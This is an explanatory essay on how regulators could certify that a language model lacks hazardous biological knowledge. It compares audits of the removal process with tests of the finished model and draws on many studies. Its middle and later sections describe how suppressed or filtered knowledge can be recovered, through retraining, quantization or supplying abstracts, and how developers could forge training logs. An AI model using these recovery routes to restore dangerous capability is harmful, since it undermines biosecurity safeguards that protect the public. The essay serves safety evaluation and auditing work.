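# Combining process audits with spot-checks of finished models when certifying knowledge removal

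## What is certified when a model is said to lack some knowledge

Knowledge removal is any step meant to leave an AI model without a defined body of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Suppose a developer announces that its new language model cannot help anyone work with a certain class of pathogens, because its engineers kept the relevant texts out of the training data. If a regulator asks for proof, the developer can hand over records of what its engineers did, and the regulator can test the finished model with questions. The records and the model's answers support different statements about the model, so a certificate is of little use until its readers know which statement is being certified.

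No certification scheme for knowledge removal appears to be in force, but developers already claim that their models lack some knowledge. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, developers have sometimes cited filtered training data to justify releasing a model's weights openly. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that make up a model, can run the model and alter it at will. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, gives Evo 2, an open biological model, as an example of a system whose developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse.

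### How a model acquires knowledge, and how developers try to take it away

A language model learns by predicting text. Training software feeds it a passage, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the parameters encode a lot about the world, because encoding some virology, for example, helps a model predict the next word of a virology paper.

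Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that engineers cannot find one fact among a model's parameters and delete it, as they could in a database. Much of what a model can do also comes from what they call latent information, patterns that are spread across many documents and don't come from any single one.

Data filtering avoids the difficulty by removing text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology texts that might bear on weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase passed without further review. The strict version of the filter dropped every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the main phase and 9.36% of a shorter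 final phase. A looser version sent the final phase's flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples, and dropped 4.96% of that phase. An auditor could ask to see all these settings and counts.

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the unwanted knowledge. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the training adjustment on passages about the unwanted subject, making the model less likely to produce them. Other methods scramble the internal activity that the subject triggers, overwrite particular answers, or train the model to reply that it does not know. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling all of this unlearning, arguing that most of these methods change what a model says without any guarantee about what it learned.

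Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and put software between the model and its users. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes programs that detect and block suspicious queries as one of the current safeguards against biological misuse. Such a program removes no knowledge from the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

### Removal and suppression

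A model can hold knowledge that it does not express, a state called suppression. Knowledge that remains after a removal step is called residual knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of forgetting. At the lowest level, the model does not express the knowledge under ordinary questioning, but an adversarial prompt may still draw it out. At the middle level, the internal trace of the knowledge is weaker but still present. The highest level, true forgetting, would hold even against an attacker with full access to the weights, and the survey treats it as an open problem for large language models.

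A model's answers alone are not enough to determine which level it has reached. Jang and Lee (2026) make this point about the usual output-based scores in *Suppression or Deletion*. They instead search a model's intermediate layers for features tied to the supposedly deleted information, steer the model with those features while it runs, and measure whether the information returns.

How much the regulator should care whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed depends on who will hold the weights. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many legal settings people want suppressed output, and a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for attempts to get around the suppression. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the *Deep Ignorance* work, considers suppression plausibly effective only where users reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.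 If the developer in the pathogen case means to publish the weights, the model's failure to give the information when questioned is weak grounds for a certificate.

Filtering does not guarantee absence either. Scale AI, which took part in the research that Wei and colleagues describe, warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of a biological model trained on filtered data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had photographed him at Disney World.

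"Lacks the knowledge" can mislead in two further ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Missing knowledge may also be cheap to restore. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of restoring the lost performance at about 80 dollars of computing time, even for their largest models. A certificate therefore has to state whether it covers the model alone or the model with its tools, and whether it certifies that the knowledge is absent or that it is expensive to regain.

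### Three claims that come apart

Call the full documented sequence of data, software, settings and checks by which a developer removes knowledge the removal pipeline. A certificate might assert that the developer followed the pipeline. It might assert that the pipeline works, in the sense that models made with it reliably lack the knowledge. Or it might assert that this particular model lacks the knowledge. Each can be true while another is false, as these cases show for the pathogen model:

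| Situation | Developer followed the pipeline | Pipeline works | This model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter runs exactly as documented, but its keyword list misses many relevant papers | Yes | No | No |
| The filter is sound, but a team adds an unfiltered biology collection late in training | No | Yes | No |
| The team skips a sound filter, but the model is too small to have learned the subject | No | Yes | Yes |
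| The filter has large gaps, but the training data held almost nothing on the subject | Yes | No | Yes |
| The team follows a sound pipeline, and this run is one of its rare failures | Yes | Yes | No |

Two studies come close to the first row in practice. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) examines requests to stop a model reproducing a song or a book. Someone must first choose which passages in the training data to give the unlearning software, and the natural ways of choosing them, by keyword or by exact match, often led to weak suppression. The software can work as documented and still fail because it was given the wrong passages. A developer filtering out material on pathogens faces the same selection problem. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a classifier-based filter at Anthropic cut accuracy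 on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, so some of the capability evidently survived a filter that ran as intended.

The problem of the too-small model could arise in practice. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they could reach 50% on WMDP-Bio, a public four-option test of biology knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%. If they had stopped training much earlier, an unfiltered model would presumably have scored about as low as a filtered one. A developer with a weak model could get a low score on such a test and credit a filter that had done nothing.

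Whether a model lacks some knowledge also depends on how that knowledge is defined. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of high-school chemistry would be absurdly broad. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or the surrounding chemistry as well. Measurement can't answer that question, so the regulator has to set the boundary as a matter of policy, preferably before testing. Otherwise, the developer can narrow the forbidden subject until the model passes.

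### Deleting records is a different aim from removing a capability

Much of the published work on verifying removal concerns removing the influence of specific training examples, which is a different problem from removing knowledge. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) traces machine unlearning to privacy regulation and the need to take specific training examples out of deployed systems. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask companies to erase their personal data, and researchers wanted a way to erase the influence of those data on a model without retraining it from scratch.

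That aim has an exact definition. Let D be the training data and F the records to delete. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, also give a looser standard. For any input and any set T of possible outputs, it requires that

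e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[unlearned model's output is in T] / Pr[retrained model's output is in T] ≤ e^ε

When ε = 0, the two models' outputs are statistically indistinguishable, and when ε = 0.1, the probabilities may differ by roughly a tenth.

This definition does not mention danger. If a developer perfectly deletes one paper on a pathogen, the model can still answer questions about the pathogen from the hundred papers that remain, exactly as the retrained model would. The deletion certificate would be true, but the regulator would be no safer. Conversely, a model that refuses every question about viruses fails the deletion standard because it behaves unlike the retrained model, though it may satisfy someone who only wants the model not to answer. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the target is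 a set of identifiable data points. With hazardous subjects, the paper argues that a model may rebuild the lost capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept.

The two aims would be closer if F held every text that bears on the subject. The retrained model would then have had none of the unwanted material in its training data, and a certifier could use it as a reference to compare with the developer's model. But someone would still have to choose F. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025) add that complete retraining is generally infeasible at this scale and that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data.

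So results from the privacy literature need care when applied to pathogens. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), users plant a hidden marker in their own data, ask the company to delete the data, and then query the model to see whether it still reacts to the marker. If 5% of users take part and mark half their data, 30 queries are enough to bring the rates of false positives and false negatives below one in a thousand. The scheme requires data owners to mark their records in advance, and nobody has marked the virology literature. Even if someone had, a vanished marker would show only that the model no longer carried the influence of the marked texts. The model could still have learned the same material from other texts.

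Mercuri and colleagues propose a "certificate of unlearning" that includes source code and enough other detail for an auditor to recreate a past removal and check the claims made about it. A developer that filters out pathogen data could keep records to the same standard.

### What auditors and testers examine

A process audit examines whether the removal pipeline is sound and was followed as documented. An outcome check tests the finished model for residual knowledge. Neighbouring fields make a similar distinction. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, separates process audits from "technology-oriented audits" and uses "assurance" for the combination. Some developers in Europe must already keep part of the paperwork for a process audit, because the EU AI Act requires data management practices, technical documentation and archived system logs (*Can AI be Auditable?*,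 2025).

In a process audit of the pathogen model, the auditor would work through:

- data manifests, which list every source that went into training, including material added late;
- filter settings, such as the keyword list, the classifier's threshold and the number of documents dropped at each stage;
- logs of the training runs and the history of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model), from which an auditor can see whether the model on sale descends from the filtered run;
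- interviews with staff, and with whoever is in charge of each process, about what people do when the documented procedure is inconvenient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists documents, checkpoint histories and interviews of this sort among the things auditors of leading AI companies may need.

An outcome check can take several forms:

- questions on the removed subject, from multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Bio to rephrased, translated or deliberately deceptive prompts;
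- relearning tests, in which the tester briefly trains the model on related material and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns;
- internal measurements of the parameters, or of the activity inside the model as it runs, for traces that the answers do not reveal.

When a model is trained to refuse, testers who only ask questions can't tell from a refusal whether it has the knowledge, because a refusal looks the same either way. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also lists access to versions of a model with minimal safety training. For relearning tests and most internal measurements, the tester must have the weights, or the developer must run the procedure on the tester's behalf.

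Who chooses the test matters as much as the kind of test. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite work in which a model passed under one criterion and failed under another, and they warn that companies may present only favourable results. A spot-check is an outcome check in which the certifier, not the developer, selects the models, topics or times. The regulator in the pathogen case might pick a variant of the model that the developer had not offered, ask about a virus nobody had named beforehand, or come back six months after release. A pass is direct evidence about the model tested, on the topic tested. It supports conclusions about the developer's other models only if the developer could not have guessed which model the regulator would choose.

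## The case for certifying the removal process

A tester learns only how one model responds to the questions someone thought to ask. People who would rather certify the process make a stronger claim, that no examination of the finished model, however thorough, can justify certain statements about it.

### Why parameters do not reveal their history

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, made this argument about deletion requests under privacy law. Researchers often judged quicker alternatives to retraining by how close the adjusted parameters came to those of a model retrained without the deleted records. That standard makes sense only if a model's training data can be identified from its parameters, and Thudi and colleagues argue that it can't.

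Training on two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same parameters, to within the precision at which computers store numbers. This is possible because training software takes a batch of examples, calculates the adjustment for each one, and applies the average. Different batches can give the same average, as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5.

Suppose a customer asks a company to delete her record, and training on some other dataset without the record would produce exactly the model the company already has. By the standard of closeness, the model has already unlearned the record without being changed. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego. If two friends lent the builder identical bricks and one wants his back, the builder can return a spare without changing the castle, and no one can tell by looking at the castle whose brick it contains.

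"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". An owner who claims to have unlearned something must show that the procedure has the properties needed to remove the data's effect, and must give auditable evidence of having carried it out correctly. Even unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee about the resulting model need that evidence, because the guarantee holds only if the owner used the method.

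This argument applies only in part to the pathogen model of the previous section. A model's parameters fix its behaviour, so two models with identical parameters are equally dangerous even if their training histories differ. A regulator who cares only about the danger can ignore which history is true. Thudi and colleagues show that a certificate about training data has to rest on the process. The case for certifying the process needs further support when the certificate is about missing knowledge, and the best available support comes from experiments on data filtering.

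### From training logs to cryptographic proof

A regulator who wants to know whether the developer ran the right algorithm on the right data can start with the training log, which contains the checkpoints, batches and settings at each step. An auditor can rerun some steps and compare her results with the logged checkpoints. But Thudi and colleagues found that a developer who holds the original log can construct another that omits the deleted data and passes the same check. Their experiments used only a small classifier of handwritten digits, and they left language models to future work. Still, the finding undercuts the simplest kind of process audit, since a log alone cannot prove that data was absent from training. Developers could also falsify their records more crudely, as manufacturers in other industries have done.

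Thudi and colleagues themselves suggest verifiable computation, in which the party that runs a program also produces a mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built such a system for deletion requests. It works in rounds:

1. The company publishes short digital fingerprints of its model, its training data and its list of deleted records. It cannot feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint.
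2. When it trains, it proves that the model with the published fingerprint results from running the agreed training algorithm on the data with the published fingerprint.
3. When a user asks for a deletion, it runs the agreed unlearning algorithm, moves the record to the deleted list, and proves that it did both. The user also gets a proof that the record is no longer in the training set.
4. With every later update, it proves that no record on the deleted list has come back.

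Users, or an auditor acting for them, can check the company's proofs without seeing the data or the model. If the cryptography is sound, a company that re-adds a deleted record has a negligible chance of producing proofs that pass.

The guarantee is exact but narrow. The system accepts any unlearning algorithm the parties agree on, and one of the three that Eisenhofer and colleagues tried is a form of gradient ascent, the method that reverses the training adjustment. The company can prove that it ran gradient ascent just as it can prove a full retraining, whether or not the knowledge is gone afterwards. The system also identifies each record by its owner as well as its content, so a company could put the same text back under a new user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues exclude this case because an honest user might happen to hold the same data. The gap is serious for hazardous knowledge,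 because several websites may hold copies of the same virology paper. The proof also doesn't cover whether the company answers its users with the certified model.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a proof of correct training does not rule out a constructed training history. The trainer still chooses which examples go into each batch, and can use that freedom to preserve the influence of data it claims to have dropped. The paper proposes selecting the batches by a random draw that anyone can verify. Near-copies of the deleted record remain a problem under any draw, so the trainer would also have to prove how closely each example's effect resembles that of the deleted record, which lets an auditor flag suspicious cases. Near-copies should be less of a problem for a developer that filters out a whole subject, since the filter is supposed to catch them too.

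Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, defend process evidence from another direction, by asking how much data could stand in for a given record at all. An auditor who reruns a training step has to tolerate some mismatch, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Call the tolerated mismatch ε. Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of suitable substitutes shrinks at least as fast as

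ε^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, an auditor who tightens the tolerance a hundredfold cuts this bound by a factor of 10^20. A dishonest developer would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests on the claimed batches could expose. Dixit and colleagues also cite experimental work by Suliman and others, in which constructed batches typically left larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does.

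This makes false histories harder to sustain than the 2021 result suggests, but the reassurance is theoretical. The mathematics treats data as points in a continuous space, but text consists of discrete tokens. The auditor also needs access to the batches to test them. Her protection depends on how small an ε she can enforce without rejecting honest developers.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptographic proof of a full training run as computationally prohibitive for the kind of model behind today's chatbots. It cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than a hundred days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the time by proving only the training of adapters, small sets of extra parameters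 added to an existing model. A certifier might use proofs of that kind for a late adjustment to the pathogen model, but not for the original training, where the filtering matters.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole training run on 100 examples | Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | Eisenhofer and colleagues |
| A whole training run on 100 examples | Neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | Eisenhofer and colleagues |
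| One training step | VGG-11 | About 15 min | Earlier work cited by Liang and colleagues |
| One step of adapter training | Language model | 17 to 31 s | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
| The score on passages that an auditor chose | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 s, main operations only | Liang and colleagues |

The proof in the last row is different because Liang and colleagues gave up on proving the training. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then picks the test passages, and the developer proves what score the weights achieve without revealing the weights themselves. So the cryptography that comes closest to working at the scale of real language models certifies the result of a test on the finished model.

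Eisenhofer and colleagues mention two less demanding substitutes. A trusted auditor could verify on everyone's behalf, or the company could train inside a sealed area of a processor that signs a statement of what it ran. The sealed hardware has limited memory, the certifier has to trust its manufacturer, and training on graphics processors, which large models need, poses further difficulties. So for a large language model in 2026, a process audit still requires people to go through records, preferably while the pipeline is running.

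### Filtering, which an auditor can inspect before training

When applied to safety, the process view is based on two features of data filtering. An auditor can examine the filter before any model exists, and the effects of filtering are hard to undo. This application does not depend on the argument about parameters.

A filter is a rule for sorting text, so the auditor of the pathogen model could read its keyword list, add known virology papers to the input to see whether it catches them, and sample the documents that got through. O'Brien and colleagues, whose keyword-and-classifier filter for biology texts the previous section described, report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training took, or about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. An auditor could therefore rerun the filter and compare the list of dropped documents with the developer's, whereas repeating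 the training would be infeasible.

In practice, outsiders have had little to inspect. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result. A certifier would have to make disclosure a condition of the certificate.

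The evidence that filtering is hard to undo comes from the same work. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered data for one model and data that had passed either the strict or the looser version of the filter for the others. Two listed terms were enough to flag a document, and the team deliberately erred towards removing too much. They found no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

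For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method changes a model after training by adding small adapters that scramble the internal activity set off by hazardous text, while preserving the activity set off by harmless text. In a second version, the team also disturbed the model's internal activity during training to provoke the unwanted answers, and trained the model to withstand the disturbance.

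O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder version of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options.

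The two approaches performed about equally when the models were questioned. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better on the harder version, where the filtered models scored at chance. The results differed more when the team tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the removed subject. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison except one, an attack that manipulates the model's internal activity, scored by multiple choice. The team estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

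They also trained the models further on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with biothreats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the removed subject did not change. This matters to certifiers because ordinary customers routinely adapt models to their own documents, and they could accidentally restore knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed.

So two models can look alike under questioning but differ greatly in how long the removal will last, and in this experiment the difference came from how the developer removed the knowledge. This is the best empirical argument for auditing the process, but it also weakens the case for auditing only the process, because O'Brien and colleagues had to test the finished models to discover the difference.

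It is less clear how much resistance is enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run more. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the real barrier, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But the filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied took few resources to restore, so a certifier cannot assume that all filtered models are equally resistant.

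Filtering also leaves a model able to use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, alone or with filtering, made models resistant to this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstracts. A defender of filtering can answer that someone with a search tool could have read the abstract without the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a developer who keeps the weights private could use this weakness to give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. The certificate would then have to cover the database as well as the model.

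### Pipelines that run correctly and fail

A developer can follow a reasonable procedure exactly and still not remove the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, expected that also adding false information would work better than only leaving out true information, and an earlier small-scale experiment at Anthropic had supported this. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous biology papers with errors in them and mixed the results into the last phase of training. An auditor who checked the plan against the records would have found nothing wrong. Yet the false documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the removed subject. The team suspects that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them exploit cues in the test questions.

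Defenders of the process view can reply by pointing to Thudi and colleagues' first requirement, that the procedure be capable of removing the data's effect. A developer should establish this by experiment before anyone certifies the pipeline. Once experiments show that a filter works, evidence that the developer applied it in the same way for the next model is evidence that it worked there too.

I find no flaw in that reply as a matter of logic, but it gives up a good deal.

 

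The certificate then rests on outcome checks of earlier models and on the assumption that the new model is similar enough for those results to apply. However, filtering may work differently in larger models.

### What a model might work out for itself

Even if a filter removes every document on the forbidden subject, a capable model might still be able to infer the missing knowledge from the documents that remain. Barez and colleagues raised this worry about unlearning, and it applies equally to filtering.

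As a partial answer, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works poorly on tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up without any precise knowledge. This may explain why other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Filtering works better on scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small share of the documents. A model trained on every general biology textbook still has no way to deduce the result of a particular experiment missing from its training data. The filtered models' chance-level scores on the harder test fit this explanation, since the models kept their general abilities but apparently could not use them to rebuild the missing facts.

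The explanation remains a hypothesis, and those models were a weak test of it. They were less capable than other open models of their size, had no training in following instructions, and were tested only on short factual questions. A stronger model that reasons at length might infer more from the same general biology. The developer's remaining option is to widen the filter to cover the material that supports the inference, but each widening removes more of the biology that legitimate users want.

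## The case for certifying the finished model by testing it

An auditor who has read every line of a filter still doesn't know how much a capable model will work out from the biology that got through. A tester can find out by testing the model directly. People who favour outcome checks apply this reasoning more generally, because harm comes from what a model can do, and a tester can observe that. If the pathogen model can't help anyone work with the pathogens, messy developer records matter little to a regulator worried about misuse, and perfect records don't make up for a model that can help.

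Testing also requires less trust in the developer. Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can construct a false training log. A tester who holds the weights has to trust the developer about little more than whether it will release those same weights, and she can check that later by comparing digital fingerprints. This advantage shrinks if the developer keeps the weights and runs the tests for her.

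Finally, a method that works on average can fail on a particular model. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models altered with RMU, a method that pushes a model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern. After some retraining, RMU models made with one group of settings recovered none of the removed answers, while those made with another group recovered 69.5%. A certificate stating only that the developer used RMU would cover both groups. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tried 12 unlearning methods on four language models and found that a method's effect on the parameters also depended on the model and the subject. A method's success on an earlier model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a new one.

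### Multiple-choice questions and written answers

The easiest check to run is a set of questions, such as WMDP-Bio. The tester should vary the questions, because a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another. *GONE* (2026) does this systematically, with paraphrases of each removed fact, questions that reverse it, and questions that reach it in several steps.

A low multiple-choice score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model can no longer write properly. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) used 12 methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. These included RMU and NPO (negative preference optimization, which trains the model to treat the unwanted text as answers to avoid). The RMU and NPO models scored 27% and 28% on multiple choice, barely better than guessing, so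 a certifier would have judged them alike. On one sample question, both switched from the right option to the same wrong one. When the team asked for an answer in words instead, both produced nonsense, and the NPO model repeated a single string of characters.

Written answers give the tester more information, but they need grading. Fan and colleagues first showed each model two worked examples of the expected format, so that it would not fail on format alone. A second model then judged whether the correct answer followed from the response. The unaltered model passed on 70% of questions, the RMU model on 16% and the NPO model on 2%. A model altered with ELM, which trains it to answer as a novice would, still passed on 38%. Two other graders produced much the same ranking.

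The NPO result looks like the best of these, but NPO also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions and do arithmetic, and this damage largely did not show up in the multiple-choice tests of general ability. A tester who sees a score near zero should check that the model can still answer ordinary questions. If it can't, the model may still have the knowledge but be unable to generate coherent text that reveals it.

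Someone without the weights can learn a little more if the developer reveals the probabilities the model assigns to text. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) swapped some words in a passage for near neighbours and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. The error varied less around unlearned passages than around passages the model had kept or never seen. A small classifier, calibrated on up to 1,000 labelled examples, could use this difference to sort the passages. Cohen and colleagues interpret the pattern as residual memorisation. It is at least a sign that somebody unlearned the passage, which might expose a developer who claimed to have filtered it out of the training data. It is weaker evidence that a user could recover the content.

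### Relearning tests and the need for a reference

Questions measure the model as it stands. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to make models forget, argues that testers should also look at how easily a model relearns with minimal guidance. A relearning test for the pathogen model would go like this:

1. The tester obtains the developer's model and a reference model, which never had the unwanted material in its training data.
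2. She trains both, with identical settings, on the same small quantity of related biology.
3. At intervals, she tests both on facts that this biology does not contain.
4. If the developer's model gains those facts sooner or more completely, it probably held something that the reference model lacked.

Without the reference model, she couldn't distinguish recovery from ordinary learning. *UNO* (2025) shows how much this comparison matters in relearning tests on image generators that had unlearned one category of picture. The tests used 20 examples and 50 training updates. For handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten category than the retrained reference did, while for photographs of celebrities, every one produced more.

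The choice of training material also affects the result. Fan and colleagues retrained their models for 100 steps on the removed biology, and separately for 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as school arithmetic. Retraining on the biology restored more of the removed knowledge. Among the simpler methods, NPO and related methods generally resisted this retraining better than RMU did, but RMU held up better than NPO against the unrelated tasks on the multiple-choice measure. A developer allowed to choose the training material could therefore choose whichever made its method look better.

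Some alterations need no training, such as the common practice of compressing a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Fan and colleagues took an NPO model that had unlearned material from the Harry Potter books and compressed it to four bits per parameter. Its score on a test of that material rose from 2.1 to 30.3. The same compression left the NPO model's biosecurity score at 28%. A tester can run this check with little computation, but a good result on one subject is weak evidence of a good result on another.

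Reference models are the expensive part of testing because they normally require full retraining. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) offers a test that doesn't need one, but it was designed for privacy deletions. If the developer filtered its data, its own model is supposed to be the kind that would serve as a reference, so the regulator would have to find another. A smaller model or a competitor's model would differ from the developer's in much more than the missing knowledge.

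### Measurements inside the model

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) puts forward the conjecture that existing unlearning methods achieve only suppression. Internal measurements can test this.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, 2026) recorded the activity in a model's final hidden layer before and after unlearning. They trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether a passage belonged to the material marked for removal, and estimated how much of that information the two versions shared. The maximum is one bit, since the answer is yes or no. Models retrained without the material had 0.002 or 0.003 bits. In one comparison, the unlearning method NPO and its simplified variant SimNPO both scored 0.73 on a standard output test, but retained 0.23 and 0.13 bits respectively.

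The models with more residual information were also easier to attack, which suggests that the traces matter in practice. But the measurement only tests whether the model's activity distinguishes the removed passages from others, and doesn't establish that the model could state what the removed passages contain.

Ataee and Triantafillou looked at the parameters instead, measuring how sensitive the model's prediction error on a text is to small changes in them. On one model that was supposed to lose hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1% on the target texts. Another method, RMU, changed it by about 7% on the target texts and 6% on related texts that the model was supposed to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that even a large change does not prove the knowledge was removed.

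### An audit of 398 unlearned models

Song and colleagues asked whether an internal measurement can predict the result of a relearning test. They audited 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. Each model had learned facts about fictitious authors and then undergone unlearning for some of them. The reference model had learned only about the authors whose facts the other models were meant to retain. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover hazardous knowledge, and none of the 398 models had knowledge removed by data filtering.

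The audit begins with questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. If the model produces the name, the audit drops that question, since ordinary tests would catch it. For the other questions, the team took the activity partway through the model and used an approximation of the remaining layers to turn it into a ranking of words. If any part of the author's name appeared in the top ten, they counted the model as having internal access. With A as the share of questions on which a model has access, its score is

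(A of audited model − A of reference model) / (A of original model − A of reference model)

A score of 0 means no more access than the reference model has, and a score of 1 means as much as before unlearning.

Of the 398 models, 85% had more access than the reference model, and 73% had significantly more. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the reference. Many of the high-scoring models had passed the standard output tests.

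| Method | What it trains the model to do | Above reference | Significantly above | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Reply that it doesn't know | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | Copy its own predictions, with the unwanted words made less likely | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | Scramble its internal activity on unwanted text | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | Prefer alternative answers | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
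| GradDiff | Do worse on unwanted text and keep its performance on the rest | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | Avoid the unwanted answers (simplified NPO) | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the real answer | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | Avoid the unwanted answers | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |

IdkNLL, which only trains models to say that they don't know, is close to pure suppression, because the median model had as much internal access as before. But knowing the method was of limited use, because models made with the same method differed widely. Half of the NPO models scored zero or below, yet about a quarter had significantly more access than the reference model.

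These rankings also conflict with those of Goel and colleagues, who used invented authors as well. They found that RMU left the least residual information of the five methods they tried, far less than NPO. The difference may come from the models' settings or from the two measurement techniques detecting different traces. Either way, a certifier who relied on one internal measurement would risk choosing a misleading one.

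The team then retrained a subset of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. The rank correlation between the score and the number of steps to recovery was −0.70, so models with more internal access generally recovered sooner. The score predicted how much came back less well, with a correlation of 0.35 across the subset and only 0.18 among models that had passed an output test for forgetting. The last figure should worry a certifier, who would mostly use the score on models that had passed, because a model that fails ordinary questioning doesn't need an internal measurement.

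The score also could not identify which facts would return. Its predictions rated 0.504 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a shared route to many facts, so relearning a few reopens it for the rest. A regulator could use the score to rank whole models by fragility, but not to establish that a specific dangerous laboratory step has been permanently removed.

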